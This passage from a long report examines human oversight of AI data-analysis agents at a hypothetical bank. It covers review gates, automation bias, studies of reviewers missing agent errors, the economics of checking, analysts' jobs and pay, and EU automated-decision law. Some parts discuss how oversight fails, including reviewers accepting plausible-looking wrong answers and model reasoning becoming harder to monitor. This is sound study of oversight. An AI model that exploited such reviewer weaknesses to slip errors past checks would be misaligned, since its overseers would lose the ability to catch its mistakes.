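The middle term is the benefit of general oversight, which shrinks steadily as effort moves to the gate. The last term is the "coordination burden" of handling many candidates. Effort at the gate reduces this burden, quickly at first and then more slowly. The best split is where a little more effort would do equal good in either place. Setting the slope to zero gives c × n × a × e^(−a × s) = z, and solving for s gives the formula.

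The result follows mostly from the assumptions in the burden term, which are that every extra candidate adds the same burden and that candidates are harder to handle when they are more alike. Similar candidates could arguably be easier to handle, since choosing wrongly among near-identical ones does little harm. Nobody has measured a, z or c for a real reviewer, and the experiment never varied how people divided their effort. With the bank's 144 possible specifications as candidates and the other numbers unchanged, the formula's recommended effort at the gate is 134% of what is available.

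When the share is zero, the reviewer in the researchers' equation still spends all the effort on general oversight, so calling this full automation, as they do, overstates it. The averages in their model exist only when c is greater than 1, and the share can then reach zero only if effort at the gate is less productive than general oversight.

The formula doesn't account for how serious a mistake would be, so a chart for a staff newsletter gets the same gate as a report to the regulator. It also uses a fixed number for the gate's productivity, which assumes a reviewer is as useful at the fortieth approval of the day as at the first. Research on automation gives good reason to doubt that.

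### Why supervising can be harder than doing

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial control rooms. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people are bad at watching for something that rarely happens. Taking over also requires skills that fade without practice, and a failure may demand more skill than ordinary work did. For the same reason, an analyst who hasn't merged two tables by hand for a year is poorly prepared to judge an agent's most difficult merge.

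Later experiments support much of this. Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 of them in a 2014 meta-analysis, *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. More automation improved performance and reduced workload while the system worked, but people who had relied on more automation did worse when it failed. The harm was most likely when automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions. By that standard, an agent that estimates each customer's risk of leaving is safer to supervise than one that chooses who gets an offer. However, the experiments mostly involved control tasks in which people had to react quickly, whereas an analyst can take an afternoon to check a result.

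Following a machine's wrong advice is one form of automation bias, and it varies with who is doing the work. In an experiment reported in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), where an AI system gave advice, the rate of automation bias was 9.0% among members of the American public and 3.9% among cadets at West Point, the US military academy. The experiment didn't cover the other form, which is failing to notice a problem because the machine didn't flag it. That would be the more likely error at the bank, where no message warns that salaries have moved.

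Experts doing their own work may be even less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) finds that many of the studies that showed this bias used paid online workers, who had little reason to care about the answer. When experts did a task from their own job, the bias was much weaker or absent. This is encouraging for the bank's analysts, who do care, although caring can cause a different problem.

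Ferman and Finamor (2025) embedded an experiment in a World Bank recruitment test (*There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases*). The 1,036 candidates read about six real trials in which teaching programmes had worked, then analysed invented data from a trial of a similar programme. The data used 99 to mark a missing test score, as the accompanying notes explained. The true effect was about zero, but candidates who forgot to remove the 99s found either a clear benefit or a clear harm, depending on which version of the data they had been randomly assigned.

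Candidates were almost 20% more likely to catch the mistake when it produced the unexpected result. They were checking their own code, with a job at stake, so it seems unlikely that people would be more even-handed with code they had never seen. If the bank's managers hope that lower fees work, they are less likely to catch an agent's error that favours lower fees than one that counts against lower fees.

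### What analysts look at

Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, watched 22 people at a software company check analyses by an AI assistant. They recorded 52 checks, and 39 of the analyses contained errors. In 41 of the checks, people began by reading the explanation or the code to find out what the AI had done. They often turned to the data only after something seemed wrong.

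Checking the procedure first can make a wrong answer more convincing, though it is a reasonable place to start. One participant doubted a result, compared the explanation and the code with the data, and decided that the result "looked more or less correct" when it was wrong. Looking at the data revealed mistakes that weren't visible in the procedure. For instance, when the AI selected products by the brand Nivea, one participant saw in the table that it had left out the brand Nivea Men. The assistants of 2023 made cruder errors than current agents do, so reviewers now have fewer obvious signs that an analysis needs a closer look.

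*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that people checking a web-browsing agent's answers had the same habit, often accepting a wrong answer because the steps looked sensible. When a flowchart summarised the agent's work, people recognised only 39% of the wrong answers as wrong. The figure was 65% with a summary organised around the task's requirements, although the tasks differed somewhat between the two designs.

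Software developers take similar shortcuts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Reviewers also can't rely as much as before on a model's visible reasoning, the notes it writes while it works, because models increasingly solve hard problems without writing their reasoning down, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026).

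Expert knowledge helps people decide what to look at, but it can also help them explain an error away. Hugie, Hatscher and colleagues (2026), in *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, observed ten researchers who used Claude Science, Anthropic's tool for scientific analysis, on their own images of tissue. In one session, the agent flagged some unusually large cells. The researcher looked at the images and concluded, "Okay, these are just big cells." They looked large because the agent had chosen an unsuitable method for drawing the cell boundaries. At the bank, an analyst who sees few old accounts in a table could likewise conclude that old customers tend to leave.

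Checking was also difficult. Eight of the ten had trouble following what the agent was doing. All ten wanted to see images before trusting a result, but the agent produced only still pictures, so four opened the data in separate software. One got a usable view only 24 minutes after the first failed attempt. About half of the recorded inspections were glances. Hugie and colleagues didn't assess whether the analyses were biologically correct, so their study can't show whether a close look caught more errors than a glance.

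A reviewer who sees only the finished result has even less information. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes a study by Wang and Wang in which people gave a coding agent feedback based only on its visible output, and the agent never fully completed a task. The reviewers could see that something was wrong but couldn't identify the fault, because many different faults in a program can produce the same wrong output.

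### Which kinds of help improve a check

A better display might help reviewers who struggle with long records. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built one that listed each task's requirements, stated the agent's assumptions and linked both to the evidence. Twelve people each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, four with the new display and four with the old one.

Overall accuracy was 73% with the old display and 77% with the new one, a difference of two judgements out of 48. The paper's averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the small gain came entirely from accepting more right answers. People caught errors faster with the new display, in 230 seconds on average, down from 271. But when they missed an error, their confidence in the wrong answer rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. Twelve people are too few for a precise estimate,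 but a bank that judged the new display by its users' confidence would have thought it much more successful than it was.

Explicit warnings did better in a small study of MUSE, a tool that monitors data science agents. People succeeded in 90% of tasks under two conditions and in 50% under a third, which gave no explicit warnings of possible mistakes (*MUSE*, 2026). Judging from the statistics, the study had only about 15 participants.

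The agents' most common mistake, at 56%, was an unverified assumption about what the data meant, such as taking a column called "closed" to include every lost customer. Yet participants paid less attention to warnings about meaning than to other warnings. An analyst who is warned that a column has gaps knows what to fix, but has to ask someone whether "closed" means "lost".

What the reviewer sees first can also matter. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports experiments in which people checked factual claims with an AI assistant. Showing them the assistant's verdict made them more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy did not improve. Showing them only the evidence the assistant had found raised their accuracy from 61.5% to 79.3% on the claims it had judged correctly, and did not reduce it on the others. At a gate, the analyst would therefore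 see the merged table and some sample records before reading the agent's conclusion that nothing is wrong.

### More work than people can read

An HLER run takes 20 to 25 minutes, so one computer could complete about 20 studies in a working day. If a careful decision takes 20 minutes at each of the three gates, reviewing them would take 20 hours. The bank would have to hire reviewers, run fewer studies or let people decide faster.

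*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a software company that faced the same choice. In June 2025 the company set out to use AI to double the number of code changes per engineer, and by April 2026 it had succeeded. The total number of changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

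| Share of code changes with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

A typical reviewer wrote about as many reviews with comments each month as before, but gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed capacity for careful review and to have approved the extra work without it.

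He and colleagues found no sign that quality collapsed. The share of changes that engineers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly. This suggests that much of the lost review may not have been needed, or that AI reviewers made up for it. However, people tend to notice faulty software because something crashes or a customer complains. If the bank miscounts its lost customers, nothing crashes, so a low rate of corrections may only mean that nobody has checked the analysis.

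The pattern also appears outside that company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI, and typically about eight percentage points fewer of the changes with such traces. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted contributors equally, so a few very active contributors probably caused it. Among "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

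Time pressure can have the same effect on a research team within two hours. In *We Ran a Research Sprint with AI*, Sankaran and Banerjee (2026) gave three teams, made up of 12 Microsoft researchers, 100 minutes to produce an empirical paper with any of four AI tools. Observers logged 33 uses of AI. The teams visibly accepted one result and modified five, and observers recorded no decision about the other 27. Participants said they could not keep up with what the tools produced, and two teams admitted they had "plowed ahead" instead of checking.

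The paper's full title says that the AI worked and the research didn't, which is more than the evidence can support. Nobody scored the quality of the teams' work, no team worked without AI, and a busy observer could have missed decisions that people made silently. The most useful detail is that one team in effect worked out for itself where its most important gate should be. About half an hour in, it banned AI from designing the experiment, because a mistake there would have spoiled everything after it.

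### Where the bank could put its gates

That team's reasoning suggests that the bank should place an early gate at the definition of leaving. Every later figure depends on that definition, the analyst can judge it without reading any code, and nobody yet knows which result it will make more likely. The analyst should write a definition before seeing the agent's. An early gate can also be misused to select a finding. In *HLER*, Zhu and Wang (2026) discuss a first version of their system, which had only two gates, and point out that someone could have it try many questions and report only the one with a significant result. Their system logs every question it proposes, so others can see the rejected ones.

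The merged table is the next place to check. A fixed program should do most of the checking, by counting the customers before and after the merge and halting if the numbers differ. The analyst can then compare 20 complete customer records, chosen at random, with the original files. This would probably expose a merge that counts people six times, but miss a fault that affects one customer in a thousand.

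A check on the finished report is the easiest to arrange but the weakest on its own, because by then the reviewer is reading fluent text, faces a deadline and may welcome the result. It works best for blocking reports that have already failed an earlier test, as in the Chinese insurance study. Routine charts may not need human review at this stage, which would leave more time for the reports that do.

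If Bainbridge is right, analysts who only approve the agent's work will slowly lose the ability to judge it well, so the bank could have them do one study in ten by hand. That would also give the bank something to compare with the agent's version.

The bank still doesn't know whether its reviewers catch errors, and Zhu and colleagues didn't measure that either. The bank could find out by planting mistakes in some of the analyses that reach a gate and removing them before any manager sees the results. Suppose reviewers catch eight of 20 planted mistakes, or 40%. If 20 of every 100 real analyses are faulty and the real faults are about as hard to spot, 12 faulty analyses would still get through. Twenty planted mistakes give only a rough estimate of the catch rate. Reviewers who know about them may also look harder than usual, which would distort the estimate but could help them catch more real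 errors.

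## What do the tests imply for analysts' jobs and pay?

In the bank's project, agents took over 30 of the 40 hours, leaving enough work for only one analyst in four. It is a mistake to read benchmark scores as a forecast of such job losses, though people often do. A simple, standard model in economics shows where the mistake lies, even though it seems to support that reading.

### Pay when machines do part of the work

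Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, describe production as a set of tasks, each done either by people or by machines. In the simplest version of such a model, all tasks have equal weight. If there are n tasks with outputs y₁ to yₙ, total output Y is

Y = (y₁ × y₂ × … × yₙ)^(1/n)

Equal weights mean that every task earns the same share of the value of the output. If machines do a share I of the tasks, their owners receive I of every dollar and workers receive the rest:

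total pay = (1 − I) × Y

Suppose output is worth 100 and machines do 30% of the tasks, so workers receive 70. If machines come to do 50%, workers receive half of the new output, so their total pay rises only if output exceeds 140. In general, total pay rises only if output grows by more than a factor of (1 − old I) / (1 − new I), where I is the share of tasks machines do. Here that factor is 0.7/0.5, or 1.4. For the bank's project, with tasks weighted by hours, I goes from 0 to 0.75, so the factor is four. The bank would also need four times as many projects to keep all its analysts busy.

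If technology instead doubles what people produce in the half of the tasks they keep, output grows by a factor of 2^0.5, or about 1.41. Workers still receive half of the output, so their total pay also rises by about 41%.

Workers can also gain from new tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect, and in their model it always raises labour's share and the demand for labour. If machines do 50 of 100 tasks and people then take on ten new tasks, such as deciding which fee experiments on customers are acceptable, labour's share rises from 50% to about 55%. They attribute the slower growth of US employment over the three decades before 2019 to fewer new tasks, slower productivity growth and faster displacement, especially in manufacturing.

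The formula depends on the equal weights. In practice, when a task becomes nearly free, it may become a smaller part of the total cost, which leaves a share larger than 1 − I for the people who do the other tasks. The formula also describes total pay across an economy. A single bank has to pay roughly the going wage, so the effect there would mostly be fewer jobs.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) adds the amount of capital (machines and computers) to a model of this kind. While labour is scarce, automation benefits workers almost exclusively. As machines take over more tasks, total pay peaks and then falls, although output keeps growing. In the paper's illustrations, automating everything doubles output when there are equal amounts of capital and labour, and increases it elevenfold when there is ten times as much capital. An early rise in analysts' pay would therefore be poor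 evidence that later automation will raise it too.

Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* reaches a similar conclusion for 2030 with a model that sorts tasks into unchanged, augmented, automated and new. If AI raises growth to no more than about twice its normal rate, wages stay flat or rise, depending on the industry. If growth is faster than any in history, society becomes far richer, but knowledge workers' wages and job prospects suffer. These results depend on assumptions about AI's abilities and use, which users of the website can replace with their own.

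### Why a benchmark score is not I

A substitution test may not measure I directly. If an agent completes 50 of 100 tasks that analysts do, the true value of I may not be 0.5, and an estimate of the effect on pay based on that figure could be wrong.

Tests measure what AI can do, which can differ greatly from I, the share of tasks that firms actually give to machines. Anthropic cites an estimate that language models could in theory speed up or do 94% of the tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, the group that includes data scientists, but finds much less use in practice. If I were 0.94, workers in those occupations would receive 6% of the value of their output, and output would have to grow almost seventeenfold to keep their total pay at its level without automation.

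The tasks in a test also rarely match the job. Testini and colleagues found that benchmarks concentrate on preparing data and fitting models, so an agent that completes half the tasks in a benchmark may be able to do work that fills far less than half of an analyst's paid hours. If the bank redesigns the work, as at the upper levels of SAMR, a task such as matching misspelt names may disappear, and an agent's score on it will then have little bearing on anyone's pay.

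The model's simplest form also treats the decision about each task separately, but in a data project the quality of each step affects the value of the others.

### When the quality of one step limits the rest

Economists use "O-ring production" for work in which one bad step can ruin the whole, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Gans and Goldfarb model this in *O-Ring Automation* by multiplying the qualities of the tasks. A worker has a fixed amount of time, so when a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend longer on the others.

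Suppose that a study at the bank has four tasks, each of which takes ten hours to do perfectly. The analyst has only 32 hours and spends eight on each, reaching a quality of 0.8 every time. An AI can clean the data or fit the model, also at a quality of 0.8. (These numbers are invented.)

| | Analyst does everything | AI cleans the data | AI cleans the data and fits the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the analyst's tasks | 0.8 each | 1.0 each | 1.0 each |
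| Quality of the AI's tasks | None | 0.8 | 0.8 each |
| Quality of the whole study | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Hours the analyst needs | 32 | 30 | 20 |

On a benchmark, the AI would match the hurried analyst at both tasks. But giving it the first task nearly doubles the quality of the study, while giving it the second saves ten hours and lowers the quality. Whether to hand over the second task depends on what the bank would do with those ten hours, which can't be learned by testing the AI.

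Gans and Goldfarb find that workers' income can rise when machines take over only some of their tasks, because the time they spend on the remaining tasks becomes more valuable. They also find that firms may have to automate several tasks together for automation to be profitable. Benchmark scores could therefore rise gradually for years with little effect on analysts' jobs and pay before a sudden change.

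In Demirer and colleagues' model of AI "chains", a person checks only the last of several AI steps. The model produces similar jumps for a different reason, and it also shows that a firm may give AI a step that people do better. Their example uses the following amounts of human time.

| Step | Cost by hand | Cost of one AI attempt, with a check | AI's chance of success | Expected cost with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
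| A | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| B | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| C | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If the firm judges each step separately, it should have a person do A and B and AI do C, at a total cost of 35.4. But if AI does all three and a person checks only C, the expected cost is 4 / (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6. The firm then gives step B to an AI that fails at it 70% of the time. Someone who looked only at a benchmark for B would have wrongly concluded that the person doing it was safe from replacement.

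The saving depends on a very good reviewer. The chain succeeds only about one time in four, so the reviewer has to reject roughly three bad results for every good one, using only the output of the last step. If the reviewer caught 90% of the failures, 22% of the results they accepted would still be wrong.

The order of the steps also affects whether using AI lowers the cost. In another of their examples, a workflow has two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the two kinds alternate, the cheapest arrangement uses no AI. If the two steps that AI does fairly well are adjacent, AI does both and the total cost falls from 28 to 24.2. A test that scored the four steps separately would give the same result for both orders.

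Demirer and colleagues found signs of this in real work. They combined data on Claude use with lists of the steps in business processes and occupations, and found that people are more likely to use AI for a step if they also use it for the neighbouring ones. A language model ordered the occupational tasks, but the pattern also appeared in business processes that practitioners had ordered themselves. This is an association, so it can't show that chaining caused the pattern.

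### The Turing trap and a reply to it

Tests that compare AI with people may also influence what developers build. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues that as machines become better substitutes for workers, the workers lose bargaining power and depend more on whoever controls the machines. He calls this danger the "Turing trap", after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. When AI extends what people can do, they remain necessary and can insist on a share of the gains. Brynjolfsson thinks AI of this kind would also create more value, but that technologists, executives and policymakers have too many incentives to pursue AI that replaces workers.

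Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb reply that technologies are hard to sort this way, because automating one person's task may extend what another person can do. An agent that writes database queries from ordinary sentences replaces the bank's analysts at that task. It also lets a branch manager who never learned to write queries find out why local customers are leaving. On this view, who gains depends mainly on whose tasks the machine takes over, so developers can set out to imitate a human skill and still help many workers.

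The branch manager example supports the reply but doesn't remove Brynjolfsson's concern about bargaining power. If hundreds of the bank's employees can now do what ten analysts did, more people benefit from the technology, but the ten have less reason to expect high pay for that skill. The two sides are partly answering different questions, one about how workers as a group fare against the owners of machines and the other about how some workers fare against others. A benchmark score can't settle either question, because with the same score one bank might dismiss its analysts and another might train its managers.

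### What checking costs

Whether the bank saves money depends heavily on verification cost, the time and money needed to check whether an AI's analysis is right. Suppose an analyst takes eight hours to do a study at $60 an hour, or $480 in total. An agent does the study for $20, but a quarter of its studies are wrong and the analyst has to redo them. That adds a quarter of $480, or $120, to the average cost of a study.

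| | Checking takes 1.5 hours | Checking takes 6 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Running the agent | $20 | $20 |
| Checking | $90 | $360 |
| Redoing failed studies | $120 | $120 |
| **Total per study** | **$230** | **$500** |
| Analyst's hours per study | 3.5 | 8 |

The bank saves $250 a study if checking is quick. If checking is slow, the analyst spends six hours on it and an average of two hours redoing work. That adds up to the same eight hours as before, so the bank is $20 worse off.

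In general, the agent saves money if checking takes less than

(1 − f) × H − a/w

hours, where f is the agent's failure rate, H is the time the study takes by hand, a is the agent's price and w is the hourly cost of the analyst. Here the limit is 8 × 0.75 − 20/60, or about 5 hours and 40 minutes.

The bank could also run the agent again after a failure. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a study would cost $147 with quick checking and $507 with slow checking. But repeated attempts often fail for the same reason, as an agent that has misread a column once may well misread it again.

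When checking is slow, more reliable agents reduce the total cost only modestly. If the failure rate fell from 25% to 5%, the total cost with six hours of checking would fall from $500 to $404, of which $360 would still be for checking. Most of the possible saving would come from spending less time on checks.

The bank can do that by making analyses easier to check, for instance with the fixed program for merging records described in the previous section, or by telling its analysts to check less. Both reduce the recorded cost. Suppose an analyst takes half an hour to skim each report and catches 40% of the faulty ones. A study then costs $20 for the agent, $30 for the skim and an average of $48 for redoing the work when the analyst catches a fault, or $98 in total. Managers also receive a wrong answer in 15% of studies.

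The bank saves $382 compared with doing the study by hand, assuming that the analyst would have got it right. It comes out ahead only if acting on a wrong study costs less than $382/0.15, or about $2,550, on average. A mistaken decision about fees for thousands of customers could easily cost more. But the saving appears in the accounts immediately, while the loss may appear months later, when customers leave and nobody connects this with the study. Oversight can therefore look like waste to a manager who sees only the cost per study.

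This affects pay as well as headcount. With quick checking, the bank would need about 2.3 times as many studies to keep its analysts' hours unchanged. Demirer and colleagues suggest that a firm might hire one worker, possibly with fewer skills, to verify the output of a long chain. That is plausible when checking is easier than doing the work, as with a chart whose totals anyone can compare with the source. In data analysis, the reviewer may have to notice a bad definition or a missing group of customers, which can take more skill than writing the code did. Employers who understood this would pay reviewers well, because otherwise they would probably get the half-hour skim.

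### What the usage data show

Anthropic's Economic Index is the main public source on whether people delegate work to AI or collaborate with it. In September 2025, Anthropic classed 77% of business uses through its programming interface as automation, compared with about 50% of uses in the chat application. (The 97% given earlier is the share of tasks for which automation was the more common pattern.) PPC Land reports that augmentation, Anthropic's term for collaborative use, rose from 52% to 53% of conversations in the chat application in the three months to February 2026. Automation fell sharply in the business data over the same period, but PPC Land attributes this to a change in how workflows were classified.

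In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) also rates how much Claude decides for itself, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). Sessions in Claude Code scored an average of 0.37 points higher than conversations in the chat application and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. About two-thirds of the gap arose because people delegated more in Claude Code for the same kind of work. For a blog post, for example, the typical chat or Cowork conversation took 13 rounds, while the typical Claude Code session had one human prompt. When both used Sonnet, a gap of 0.26 points remained. This suggests that product design affects delegation, although people who choose Claude Code may also be more willing to delegate.

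Anthropic also finds that, compared with conversations about the work of the lowest-paid occupations, those about the work of better-paid ones have about 1.5 times as many turns, and Claude produces more in each turn. It says this looks more like augmenting labour than displacing it. The extra turns may mean that people contribute more, but they may also mean that Claude needed more corrections.

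The main limitation of these data for studying the economics of checking is that they cover only the conversation itself. An analyst who types one prompt and then spends six hours checking the result would count as automating the work, while one who discusses a chart with Claude for 13 rounds and never opens the data would count as collaborating. The data also don't include people whose employers stopped needing them.

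In the same report, Anthropic links about 9,700 people's Claude usage to their survey answers. Those who delegated most expected AI to take over more of their tasks, but were also the most optimistic about their pay, job security and chances of finding a new job. They may be right that they benefit, or they may be enthusiasts, though the result held up when Anthropic controlled for how long people had used Claude. About 30% of respondents worked in computer and mathematical occupations, compared with 4% of US workers, and the survey excluded infrequent users.

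Only 10% of respondents thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year. More than a third saw a greater than 60% chance that a junior colleague would lose theirs. Estimates of the share of their own tasks that AI could do were about ten percentage points lower among people with at least 15 years of experience than among people in their first year. These are opinions, but they are consistent with some of the evidence on hiring.

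### Jobs for data scientists

The US had 245,900 data scientist jobs in 2024, according to *Data Scientists*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' profile of the occupation. Median pay was $112,590 a year, or $54.13 an hour, close to the $60 in the example above. The bureau expects jobs to grow by 34% by 2034, to 328,300, compared with 3% for all occupations, because it thinks organisations will have more data and will want to base more decisions on it.

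That reason is about demand, the Y in the task model. If demand grows fast enough, employment can rise while machines do a larger share of the work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics does expect technology to reduce some jobs. Its *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34* projects declines in occupations including credit clerks, legal secretaries and customer service representatives. However, the forecast for data scientists starts from 2024, and the bureau last updated the profile in August 2025, before agents like the one OpenAI now sells were in wide use. The forecast is therefore better evidence of how strong demand was before those agents than of how they will affect it.

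Employment could also fall without layoffs. The bureau forecasts about 23,400 openings a year, but job growth accounts for only about 8,250 of them. The rest, nearly two-thirds, come from people changing occupation or leaving the workforce. If employers stopped hiring altogether, these departures alone would reduce the number of data scientists by roughly 5% a year. The companies that Anthropic interviewed described a milder version, with few layoffs but less hiring.

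Anthropic's workforce shows the same shift towards experienced staff. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that junior employees fell from 21% of its technical staff in early 2025 to 14%, and from 27% of new technical hires to 9%. About a third of the company's machine learning managers said in an April 2026 survey that they had hired fewer people because of AI, according to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026) from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

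The number of junior jobs can grow even as their share falls. According to the same article, the company tripled in size within a year. If its technical departments grew as fast, their number of junior employees doubled, even though the junior share fell by a third. Few employers grow that fast. At a bank whose data team stays the same size, the same change in shares would remove a third of the junior posts. It could also leave the bank short of reviewers later, if analysts learn to spot a bad merge by doing merges themselves.

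National unemployment figures are too broad to show whether AI is affecting analysts' jobs and pay. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained*, reports that Peter McCrory, who holds that post, sees no material rise in US unemployment due to AI. That could be true even if data scientists were doing badly. The US labour force has about 170 million people, so if every data scientist in the country lost their job, the unemployment rate would rise by less than 0.15 percentage points. To detect an effect on analysts, researchers would need recent figures on vacancies and pay for the occupation, broken down by experience.

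### From finished projects to useful ones

The Remote Labor Index comes closer than most benchmarks to measuring whether AI can replace people in paid work. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often people judge the result at least as good as a human professional's. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 in *Remote Labor Index*, when the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

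Under the checking formula, the value of such a rise depends on how long the agent's work takes to check. For the bank's $480 study, an agent that costs $20 and takes 1.5 hours to check would bring the total for each attempt to $110. It would save money if it succeeded more than 23% of the time, since $110 is 23% of $480. A rise in the success rate from 2.5% to 41.3% would therefore turn a loss into a saving, even though the agent would still fail most of the time. If checking took six hours, the agent would have to succeed 79% of the time, so it would lose money at either rate.

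The index has the advantage of testing whole projects, so an error in one step counts if it spoils the result. But its projects range from game development and architecture to data analysis, and an overall score of 41.3% doesn't show how many of the data projects succeeded. Freelance projects like these also come with a client's brief, so someone has already decided what the question is. And the score doesn't measure how long a client would need to find out that a result was bad.

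Even if AI does its tasks well, the amount of useful work may not rise in proportion. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 software developers on GitHub, a website for sharing and managing code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. The first tools suggested code as the developer typed, later agents edited files under supervision, and the newest agents work alone until they finish a task. With all three, developers made 180% more commits (recorded sets of changes to the code), but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases (packaged versions meant for users).

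The researchers explain this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as reviewing. If the earlier output grows by a factor A while the human effort stays fixed, the stage's own output grows by a factor of

[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ measures how much the stage depends on the earlier output, and σ measures how easily that output can replace human effort. The researchers estimate σ at 0.25, so ρ is −3 and the earlier output is a poor substitute for human effort. If θ is 0.5, a value chosen for illustration, doubling the code raises the next stage's output by 21%. Unlimited code would raise it by only 26%, because people still have to review the code.

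The study also looked at four places where people get software, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps had generally risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not. The extra apps may have been poor, or users may need time to find them, and the data don't show which.

Developers chose whether to adopt AI, so other differences between the groups could explain some of the effect. The researchers did match the groups on past activity and check that their earlier trends were similar. The study has little direct evidence on quality and leaves out software that companies use only internally. Most data analysis is internal too, and the researchers warn that their figures may not apply outside software.

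None of these studies follows data analysis in the same way, from the query to the decision. The closest figure is a sharp rise in the number of queries that Anthropic's data scientists handle, which 华尔街见闻 also reports, but queries are steps in the work, like software commits, rather than finished products, like releases. The bank could collect better figures by counting the queries its agents run, the reports its analysts approve and the decisions its managers change as a result. If queries triple while managers still change about ten decisions a month, the bank's bottleneck is somewhere after the analysis, and neither a faster agent nor dismissing the analysts who check the reports would remove it.

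## Where do laws and AI companies' safety rules draw the line?

The bank can decide how carefully to check a study of departing customers. It has less freedom when an analysis affects whether someone gets a loan, because EU law has special rules for decisions a machine makes without a person. AI companies draw similar lines in their safety rules, which set out what they will do once a model can replace AI researchers or greatly speed up their work.

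### When a score is already the decision

Suppose the bank has an agent build a model that estimates each loan applicant's chance of repaying. A loan officer sees this estimate and then approves or refuses the loan.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may still make such decisions if a contract with the person requires it, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

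The scope of Article 22 depends largely on the word "solely". The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* describes processing as automated when it happens without human intervention. On a simple reading, a bank would fall outside Article 22 if a loan officer clicked "refuse".

*Case C‑634/21* (2023), from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), made that reading harder to defend. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German company that supplies lenders with credit scores. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some that she believed was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also described its score as, in effect, assistance, saying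 that it only supplied information and that its partners made the decisions.

In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the referring court said that a low credit score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU held that when a lender "draws strongly" on such a score, calculating it is itself an automated decision, even though the lender sends the refusal. Otherwise, the CJEU reasoned, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not explain it because lenders generally don't have the details. The CJEU also read Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it.

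A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the CJEU relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave. Whether a score counts as a decision or as advice could therefore depend on how the lender uses it. According to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, the German court still had to decide whether the score had played a determining role in this refusal and, if so, whether SCHUFA's scoring was lawful.

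The court did not say how often a lender must follow a score for the score to count as a decision. If two lenders each receive 1,000 applications with low scores, and one refuses 980 while the other refuses 600, the score looks like a decision at the first lender and probably not at the second. But a high rate of agreement doesn't prove that officers follow the score without checking it, because if the score is good, officers who read every file might also refuse 980. To tell the difference, the lender would have to find out whether its officers catch bad scores, which few organisations know.

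The ruling also doesn't fully fit the bank's own model, because SCHUFA and the lender were separate companies, while the bank both calculates the score and makes the decision. The bank therefore can't blame anyone else for a missing explanation. For the bank, the question is whether the officer contributes enough to stop the decision being "solely" automated, which the SCHUFA case did not settle. The UK has since replaced Article 22 with its own Articles 22A to 22D, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*.

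### Adding a reviewer does not change the category

Under the GDPR, a person's involvement can take a decision outside the rule on solely automated decisions. The EU's AI Act instead classifies a system by its purpose and requires human oversight if the system is high-risk.

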